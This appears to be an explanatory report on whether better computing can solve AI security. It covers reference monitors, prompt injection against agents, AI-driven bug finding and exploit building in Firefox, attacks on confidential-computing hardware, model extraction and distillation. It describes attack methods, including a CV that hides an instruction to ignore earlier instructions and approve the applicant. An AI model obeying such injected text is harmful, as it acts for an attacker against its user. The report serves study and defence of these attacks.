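# Can advances in information technology solve AI security? Where technical fixes work and where they stop

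## What the claim says and how security engineering works

AI security is the work of protecting an AI system, its data and its users from people who deliberately attack or manipulate the system. Its methods come largely from computer security, where engineers have worked for more than fifty years on defending against hostile users and programs. Some of that work has succeeded. Encryption keeps a stolen file unreadable, a phone's operating system stops apps from accessing each other's data, and some programming languages make entire classes of bugs very hard to write. The question here is whether further progress of this kind can also solve the security problems of AI systems.

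This report examines the claim that progress in computing will not, by itself, fully solve AI security. "Advances in information technology" here covers faster hardware, better cryptography, safer programming languages, formal proof and AI tools that find or repair flaws. Fully solving a class of failure means eliminating it, so that no attacker can cause it, however long they try. Most day-to-day security work has the lesser aim of making failures rare or easy to recover from. A bank that refunds stolen money, for example, recovers from card fraud without eliminating it.

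Ordinary software as a whole fails that test too. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that nobody knew how to build a flawless system and offered eight design principles instead. A fairer comparison is with particular classes of flaw that engineers have closed, or nearly closed. One example is memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Google (2025) reported that these had fallen below 20% of the vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Much of the drop came from using Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most such errors. Some still get through because Rust lets programmers switch off some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe". The Hacker News (2025) described an overflow that Google found in unsafe code in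 an image decoder, which could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google caught it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator made it unexploitable anyway. A class of flaw can therefore count as closed even if occasional exceptions remain, and AI should be held to that standard.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from all the text so far. To write an answer, it predicts one token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, so no programmer writes the rules the model follows. Further training steers the model towards giving helpful answers and refusing requests the developer wants refused. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document under discussion as a single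 sequence of tokens.

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling tools such as a browser, a file system or email. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who wants an agent to look through recent emails for news of an event and write a short account of it in a text file. The model outputs a request for an email search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's input sequence. The model then predicts the next step from the whole sequence, and the process repeats until the file exists. Anyone who can send the user an email can therefore add text to the sequence from which the model predicts the agent's next step.

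Attackers exploit learned models in several ways. A prompt injection places instructions in content a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer meant it to refuse. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output, as when small changes to an image cause a classifier to mislabel it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

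### Attack and accident

AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone is attacking them. It partly overlaps with AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, with security covering deliberate attacks and safety covering unintended harm. In one of its medical examples, a thief steals patient records from a diagnostic system, which is a security failure even though every diagnosis may still be correct. In another, a system misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, which is a safety failure because no attacker is involved. If someone hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, both security and safety have failed.

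Usage varies, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter, but the distinction between safety and security is still useful because the remedies differ. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental corruption. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A method that works very well against accidental errors can be useless against an attacker, so a low error rate in normal use is weak evidence of security.

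### What a guarantee is made of

Suppose a photo-editing app on an Android phone tries to open a banking app's files. A *security policy* defines which actions and flows of information are allowed. Here, it lets each app open its own files but, by default, not those of other apps. According to Android's *Application Sandbox* documentation, the system assigns every app a unique user ID and runs it in a separate process. When the photo editor requests the banking app's files, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the editor's ID has permission and blocks the request because it does not. The kernel is acting as a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every requested action against the policy before it happens.

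The kernel, the hardware beneath it and the stored permissions belong to the *trusted computing base*, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The photo editor is outside it. The guarantee covers every program that could run in the editor's place, including one written by an expert attacker, so nobody has to read the app's code, judge its author or predict its behaviour. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel can escape, and according to the documentation, the individual protections are "not invulnerable".

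The arrangement also applies *least privilege*, the rule that a program or user gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it helps systems withstand flaws as much as it helps prevent them.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which a panel of experts prepared for the US Air Force, is the source of the reference monitor. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might be hostile. The study required that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. The last requirement disqualified the commercial systems of the day. One Honeywell operating system suspended its memory checks whenever it acted on a user's behalf, which made the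 whole operating system part of the security mechanism. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes the three requirements nearly word for word in control AC-25 (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*), but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that control.

### Three conditions

Guarantees like Android's rely on three conditions.

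Security engineering needs a requirement precise enough to check. In *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* (1999), Irvine complained that customers often asked only for "security", which she called meaningless. An engineer has to know who may do what to which information. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that "prevent all unauthorised use" is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, an engineer must show that someone has anticipated every possible threat. A reference monitor makes the problem manageable by working with a fixed list of actions, such as opening or writing a file, and refusing any that the policy does not permit.

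Some defences rely on a boundary the attacker cannot influence. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as non-executable, and the hardware then will not run anything stored there as code, even if an attacker wrote it. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine building a defence on a marking that worked only with some probability. In cryptography, the boundary is a hard mathematical problem instead of hardware, such as factoring a number that the attacker cannot factor even knowing the whole encryption method.

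*Lasting repairs remove a whole class of flaw.* Anderson's panel had watched "tiger teams", groups of hired attackers, break into one system after another. Vendors patched what the teams found, but Irvine recounts that the patches usually introduced new flaws, which the teams quickly exploited. Anderson also concluded that when a tiger team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. The repairs that lasted changed the design so that the error could no longer occur. For example, database programmers ended SQL injection in properly written code by sending commands and data separately.

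### The argument that AI breaks them

With the conditions stated, the claim becomes an argument that a reader can attack at particular points:

1. Engineers can eliminate a class of security failure only where they have a checkable requirement, a boundary beyond the attacker's influence and a repair that covers the class.
2. AI systems often lack one or more of these.
3. Faster or better computing does not supply what is missing.
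4. So advances in computing will not, by themselves, fully solve AI security.

A least-privilege policy for an AI agent has to change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent whose user tells it to post a comment on item 745 in a software project's issue tracker, saying that the work is done. The policy for that task would let the agent open only that page and write only in that comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the agent needs a new policy, which no app developer wrote in advance. By now the text the agent is working from may include words that a stranger posted on the page, so that text is no longer a safe basis for writing one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that rules such as "do not share sensitive data" depend on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express. Even when permissions are exact, reviewing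 them one at a time can miss risks. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of agents that have no access to sensitive data themselves but can approve access for someone else.

The boundary is weaker. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), write, "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries" (an LLM is a large language model). If the model itself decides which instructions to follow, it is part of the trusted computing base, and it takes the attacker's text as input. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 500 attempts raise the probability above 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker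 who learns from each failure should do better than this.

David C warns against repairing a system with filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

The easiest way to test whether better computing can solve AI security is to follow a malicious email into an agent. Encryption protects the email in transit, but the agent's software then decrypts it with the attacker's instruction intact. Rewriting that software in a memory-safe language removes some bugs, but the attack doesn't depend on them. Faster hardware processes the same mix of instructions and data sooner. A formal proof needs a specification, and "follow only legitimate instructions" is not yet one. Christodorescu and colleagues trace the difficulty to the assumption that every provable defence starts from, such as hardware the attacker cannot alter or a problem the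 attacker cannot solve. They find it unclear what that assumption would be for AI agents.

The argument has two limits. The second premise holds only "often", because much of AI security is conventional. The old guarantees still apply to a file of model weights on a server, for example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would extend them to agents by treating the model as untrusted, like the photo editor, and checking its actions from outside. That restores the boundary for actions, but the paper leaves open how to verify that the policy matches what the user meant. Second, nobody has shown that the third premise holds for all future designs. David C writes that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model.

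### The case for expecting a solution

Optimists can point to that gap. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and four years is very little time in security engineering. The outlook for shared computers was at least as poor in 1972, when Anderson reported that no known tiger team had ever failed to break into a system. The panel still called its central problem "neither hopeless nor solved". No system then met the conditions for a guarantee, but engineers later built some that did. Billions of people now carry phones that isolate untrusted programs from one another along the lines the panel proposed.

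AI may also shorten the wait for a cure. Mozilla has already used AI models to find large numbers of security bugs in its Firefox browser. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using models to question users about vague requests and help turn those requests into policies. They also raise the possibility of new model architectures with security rules attached to their internal workings. If "better computing" includes AI systems that do security research, the third premise seems to depend on ruling out inventions nobody has seen. Some defences can also help before there is a cure. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack, which gives defenders later steps to interrupt. An optimist can accept that some injections will succeed and still expect the damage to become small.

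This case is serious and the record of closed flaws supports it, but the parallel with 1972 is weaker than it looks. Anderson's panel could already say what a solution had to do, and its three requirements have needed almost no revision since. For prompt injection, it is still unclear what exactly it would mean to separate instructions from data when a useful agent must sometimes follow instructions it finds on a web page. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still described the problem as architectural and unsolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Even knowing the solution may not be enough. Irvine, writing 27 years after Anderson, thought engineers knew how to build sound systems and blamed customers who did not ask for them and managers who would not pay for them.

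AI-driven progress similarly depends on how well success can be checked, because automated search works best where a machine can distinguish success from failure. It can find many software bugs because a tool can run the program and detect a crash. Such a tool can also try a million injections against an agent and report which ones worked, but it cannot certify that no others exist until someone specifies what the agent must never do, in terms exact enough to check.

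## Finding and fixing software bugs

The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from Mozilla's Firefox browser. In February 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks using its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser's code for vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. The model found 22. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity bugs as it fixed in all of 2025. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 that April.

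Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be useful. The newer models were more capable, and Mozilla also ran them inside a harness, a program that lets a model write a test, run it against the browser and see whether the browser crashes. The basic instruction was that a certain part of the code contained a bug, and that the model should find it and build a test case. The harness could then dismiss any suspected bug the model failed to reproduce. Some of the bugs found were 15 or 20 years old. Others had survived years of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs.

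Of the 271 bugs the model found, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity. It bases that rating on the kind of crash a bug causes, and generally doesn't build an attack to check whether the bug can be exploited. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine. Still, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

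### Are the defects finite?

Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Automated tools used to find only some kinds of bug, and finding the rest took scarce human experts. This favored attackers, who could spend months of expert effort on a single bug. If a machine can find everything an expert can, finding bugs becomes easy for everyone, and defenders can remove the ones attackers were hoping to find.

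This works only if machines and experts can find the same bugs. Mozilla had seen no type of vulnerability that people could find but Mythos Preview could not, and none that an elite human researcher could not have found. It attributes the latter to the way engineers build browsers, in modules that people can reason about, which limits the code's complexity. It therefore claims that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that this could change if AI writes more of the code. Programs may then outgrow human understanding, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

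A program that never changes has a finite number of bugs. But Firefox changes constantly, so its number of bugs falls only if Mozilla removes them faster than new code adds them, and nobody can observe how many are left. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the old ones. Firefox 159, released in October, included 167 security patches (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 unknown vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

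So the supply of bugs to find had not run out by autumn, though it may have been shrinking. The published totals are not enough to tell. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now issues a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its own staff find, where it used to group them, and they warn against using such counts to measure security. A better measure might be how much work it takes a given model to find the next bug.

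The Firefox work also produced evidence for a different approach, making a type of bug impossible. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the browser's privileged process by default instead of repairing each case separately. When its engineers read the harness logs, they saw that the models, which didn't exist when Mozilla designed this change, had tried this route many times and failed every time.

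### The race to update

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Speed matters because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack anyone who has not updated.

AI has made it much faster to turn a known bug into a working attack, or exploit. In March, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the bugs it had found in Firefox. After several hundred attempts, it had succeeded with two bugs, and only in a test environment without the sandbox. Anthropic expected the gap between finding and exploiting bugs to close soon, and by June it largely had. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was given 18 published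 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and built exploits for eight of them. The first took just under an hour, and users would have waited another 18 days for the release containing that fix. The test covered only the engine, so a real attacker would still have had to escape the sandbox.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, removed that limitation in October. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model attacked all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack would have let the attacker read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparatory work. The attacks on the latest versions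 also relied on a second, unpublished bug, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost around $100,000 and failed.

These results show how demanding Schneier's condition has become, though they don't refute him. Defenders get a head start when AI companies give them early access to new models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Mozilla has used the time to speed up. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that it now ships weekly updates and, until a patch is out, withholds the tests that would reveal how the fixed bug works. It also plans to release fixes for the page-rendering code and the sandbox at different times, so that published fixes give an attacker only half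 of the combination at a time.

Firefox is close to the best case for patching because it downloads updates automatically. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* lists systems that may never receive a patch, such as forgotten servers, products whose makers have gone out of business, and medical devices that need regulatory approval for each change.

Somebody also has to write the patches. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and few open-source projects have nearly that many contributors. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that had been fixed, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a figure of only 217 fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to a status label that leaves out many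 fixes. Many of the reports were also recent, so the share fixed may rise. Report quality is another problem. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Górny (2026) describes the work from a maintainer's side in *The next circle of security hell*. Someone has to judge whether each report matters and check that each suggested fix works and breaks nothing else.

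### What this does for AI systems

Most of an AI system is ordinary software, so making bugs easier to find helps secure it. A company that offers an email agent runs a server that holds users' conversations, a connector that lets the model read the mailbox, and perhaps a sandbox where the agent can run code. A memory bug in the server could leak those conversations, and a flaw in the connector could give a stranger access to the mailbox, even if nobody deceives the model. If the agent browses the web with Firefox, security fixes to Firefox protect it as they would protect a person.

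Bugs in this surrounding software can also affect what a model does. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) mentions a coding error involving an invalid number that caused uncontrolled acceleration. Khlaaf therefore wants AI developers to keep applying conventional software checks to their infrastructure, but she is doubtful about relying on them for the model itself.

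### Repairing a program and repairing a model

One of the bugs that Mozilla published involved tables on web pages. Firefox stored a row count in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. The code was supposed to cut off larger values, but a special table setting let a page get around the check and overflow the field. An engineer can repair a bug like this in four steps:

1. Locate it. The test case crashes the browser, and the engineer traces the crash back to the field.
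2. Change the code, for example by adding the missing check.
3. Test the change. The original test case should crash the old version and leave the new one running. A separate set of tests checks that ordinary tables still work.
4. Ship the new version.

Anthropic found that AI agents write much better patches when they can run both kinds of test themselves, although it still recommends human review. The engineer also has evidence beyond the tests, because they can read every line of code that writes to the field and conclude that no table will overflow it again.

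In the previous section, a recruiter's model approved a candidate because of a hidden instruction in the CV. To fix this, the developer first collects examples: the original CV, versions with the instruction reworded, and honest CVs so that the model doesn't learn to reject everyone. The developer can then retrain the model on those examples. It is quicker to add a rule to the developer's instructions telling the model to ignore commands inside CVs, but the model may not follow it. Finally, the developer tests the model on examples it has not seen.

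There was no step for locating the fault. The training program and the recruiter's software may both have run exactly as intended. As Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". The approval came from a calculation involving a vast number of weights, and the same weights produce sensible answers about other CVs. Researchers can sometimes link a behaviour to particular parts of a model, but those parts often contribute to other behaviour.

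For the same reason, retraining can have side effects. A model that has learned to ignore commands in CVs might also ignore a legitimate request to follow the format in an attached document. Software patches cause side effects too, but a change to how a browser lays out tables is unlikely to affect how it encrypts passwords, so engineers know roughly where to look. A model's weights aren't divided into parts that people designed and can check separately, as a browser's code is. Mozilla relied on that division when it argued that it could expect an end to the bugs in Firefox.

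The "finite defects" argument is therefore hard to apply to AI models. The number of possible inputs to a model is finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of just 20 tokens. Nobody can repair failures at that scale one input at a time. Developers have to hope that a much smaller number of causes produces these failures and that training can remove those causes. Training on some attacks often helps against others, and a later section covers how well this holds up against determined attackers. But there is no known way to list the causes and confirm that each one has been removed.

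Testing can't show that the model is secure against attack either. Suppose the retrained model handles 3,000 new CVs without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than one CV in a thousand, if the test CVs are a random sample of those the model will receive. But an attacker can keep rewording a CV until something works, so the random-sample assumption doesn't hold for attacks, and the 3,000 passes give no upper bound on how often they will succeed.

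Shipping a fix is the one step that can be easier for a model than for ordinary software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. For an open-weight model, shipping a fix is harder than for ordinary software, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about safeguards, which no lab can enforce once the weights are public.

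### Which testing practices carry over

AI developers have borrowed many of their testing methods from older fields. Khlaaf argues that they often adopted these methods without the conditions that made them useful.

Failure-mode analysis comes from hardware engineering. Engineers list a machine's components, work out how each can fail, and use measured failure rates to decide which need attention. This works for parts that wear out at random, such as valves. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic. The oversized table crashed Firefox because of a design mistake, and would do so whenever someone loaded it. The method suits AI models even less, because a model's behaviour emerges from the whole and engineers can't list the function of each weight. It might still help with the hardware an AI system runs on, as part of a broader analysis.

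The meaning of "red teaming" changed when the term moved from computer security to AI. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term now means probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Khlaaf would call that stress testing. It is useful for finding examples of harmful outputs, but it is a poor test of whether anyone would notice a real attack. Her paper predates most of today's agents, and the original meaning fits them rather well. A red team could send a malicious email to a company's agent and see whether staff spot the resulting data theft and how quickly they stop it.

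Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so the organisation needs a way to decide which reports are valid. For a browser, a reproducible crash is strong evidence. For a model, some proposed bounties would reward reports of harmful behaviour, but reasonable judges may disagree about what counts as harmful. A bounty would probably work better for models if it set a target that a machine can check, such as getting an agent to send a particular file to an outside address.

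Severity scores are unreliable even for software. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Xiao and colleagues tested 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and used one of the "unlikely" ones to take full control of the machine. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Microsoft's ratings reflect what human attackers can do.

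With a model, the score also depends on where people use it. The same successful prompt injection might produce a silly answer in a chatbot but let an attacker steal a user's mailbox through an agent. Engineers of self-driving cars define the conditions a car can handle, such as motorways in clear weather, and assess its safety within them. Khlaaf proposes doing the same for each use of a model. This makes the assessment manageable, but it can't establish that a model is safe in general.

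Vulnerability disclosure depends most on there being a fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before publishing the details. AI is already straining this procedure for ordinary software. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from public clues while the details are still secret.

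Reporting an attack on a model privately is still worthwhile, since the developer can train against it or restrict what the agent may do. Deciding when to publish is difficult, because a published prompt injection may work again with only a change of wording. The details of the table bug, by contrast, are of little use to an attacker once most users have the patched browser.

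## Protecting model weights and training data with cryptography and access control

A trained model can also be treated as a file of numbers, which is what a thief would want. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a laptop's disk. The owner usually wants to keep the file secret, and everyone who relies on it wants to know that nobody has tampered with it. Security engineers have worked on both problems for decades, so conventional methods ought to work better here than anywhere else in AI security.

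### Keeping the file secret

A company can start by encrypting the weights wherever it stores them (encryption at rest). Someone who steals the disk then gets bytes that are useless without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so no foreseeable computer will find it by trying them all. The thief's best option is to steal the key or get an authorized person to decrypt the weights. Companies therefore keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key for approved programs without revealing it. Access control rules determine which people and programs are approved. A company can also require two employees to approve any copying of the weights, so that bribing one is not enough.

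The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal. If the servers that hold them can send out only one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. The limit can't be zero, because the servers have to send answers to customers. A service that produces 10 billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, sends out 40 gigabytes of text daily, so a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would need at least 50 days to copy two terabytes.

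These measures work as well for weights as for any other secret file, but it is difficult to cover every route of attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, and a company competing on price may not want to pay for defences against all of them.

Encryption at rest does not protect model weights while the model is running. An ordinary server must keep the unencrypted weights in memory for the processor to use, and anyone who controls the operating system can copy them from there.

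### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, decrypts it only inside the processor and proves to outsiders which code is running. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's servers without trusting the cloud company's staff:

1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
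2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a secret key that the chip's maker vouches for. Engineers call this signed report an attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The isolated machine decrypts the weights and answers customers, while the cloud company's own operating system can read only encrypted memory.

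The trusted computing base is now the chip, its built-in software and the maker's signing keys. The cloud company's administrators are outside it.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts for *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the field that ranks confidential computing fourth in importance. They think companies can build it now with existing chips such as Nvidia's H100, and they report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are already working on it for models that serve customers. But they call the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". Chip makers have no common format for attestations, and operators lack tools for monitoring machines they can't look inside. Most of the work covers running a finished model, although training involves data and unfinished models that are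 just as sensitive.

The agenda also concludes that this hardware was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries, such as states. To resist them, it proposes a *secure weight module*, a sealed device that stores the weights and can do almost nothing except run the model. It expects the module to take several years to develop. Leading firms estimate 18 months to four years for the tamper-resistant casing alone. Some of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security services and disclose that they could profit from its recommendations. This is a reason for caution about how the agenda ranks its proposals, but less so about its list of technologies that don't exist yet.

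In October 2025, researchers showed that they could build the equipment for a physical attack on the existing hardware for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device, an interposer that sits between the processor and a memory module and records everything that passes between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

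The traffic they recorded was encrypted, but the server chips encrypt deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same. The researchers watched an Intel chip sign a message, a calculation that repeatedly looks up values in a small table. They matched the encrypted lookups to entries in the table and so worked out the secret signing key piece by piece. Intel's attestations depend on this key, and the researchers took it from a fully updated machine. They could use it to sign a report stating that any software on any computer was running inside protected hardware. They also passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing while running programs with no protection. In the cloud example, an attacker could forge the report in step 2, and the developer's key server would then send out the key to the weights.

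The Hacker News (2025) reports that two related attacks had come out only weeks earlier. One of them, Battering RAM, used a device costing about $50. No software update will fix the problem on current chips, because Intel has indicated that updates can't change the memory encryption. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, since its product was never meant to resist physical attacks.

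That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where an attacker would first have to get in and open the server. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest verifying that a chip is in a secure location before trusting it. Gekker and colleagues also hope that companies will run secret models on their customers' own servers. The position is much less reassuring in that case, because the customer who might attack the hardware owns the building it is in.

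Attackers don't always need physical access. AMD's chips derive their signing key partly from the version of the chip's built-in software, so that no one can pass off a machine running an old, flawed version as updated. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on the first generation of these processors that uses software alone to extract the secret from which those keys are derived.

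These failures are serious but familiar, and better hardware could fix them. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The company gave up some of that protection to reach a terabyte. Engineers know what property they need to restore and roughly why it is hard to provide for large memories, so the optimists' faith in progress seems justified on this part of the problem.

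### What a customer can learn from the answers

Suppose all of that hardware worked perfectly. The developer would still be selling answers, and answers carry information about the model.

Hardware security modules solve a similar problem. A bank's module may sign a billion transactions with the same key, and cryptographers design signatures so that seeing all of them doesn't help anyone forge another. Gekker and colleagues point out that this took decades of research and that AI models have no equivalent. Building one may also be fundamentally harder, because a model's useful answers show what it has learned, and another model can be trained to generalise from them.

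In model extraction, the narrowest form of the problem, an attacker works out the weights themselves. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how far this can go in their 2024 paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a large table of weights to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. If *h* is 1,024 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. The researchers sent in more than *h* prompts, reconstructed the scores and found *h* by counting the independent directions. The same calculation also yields the table, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

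"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that uses API queries to recover a model's final layer, the table of weights that turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. The attack extracted the entire table from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered the size of the internal state, and the estimated cost of extracting the table was less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The published method recovers only that layer, so it doesn't give an attacker a working copy of the model.

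A rival may not need the weights if it can copy the model's behaviour. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the effect in its January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a model with 32 billion weights on 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without examples from R1.

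Companies can also do this to each other's models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company accused Alibaba of a campaign that, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, involved 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

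| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The US government has made similar accusations. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation. The agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged that these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

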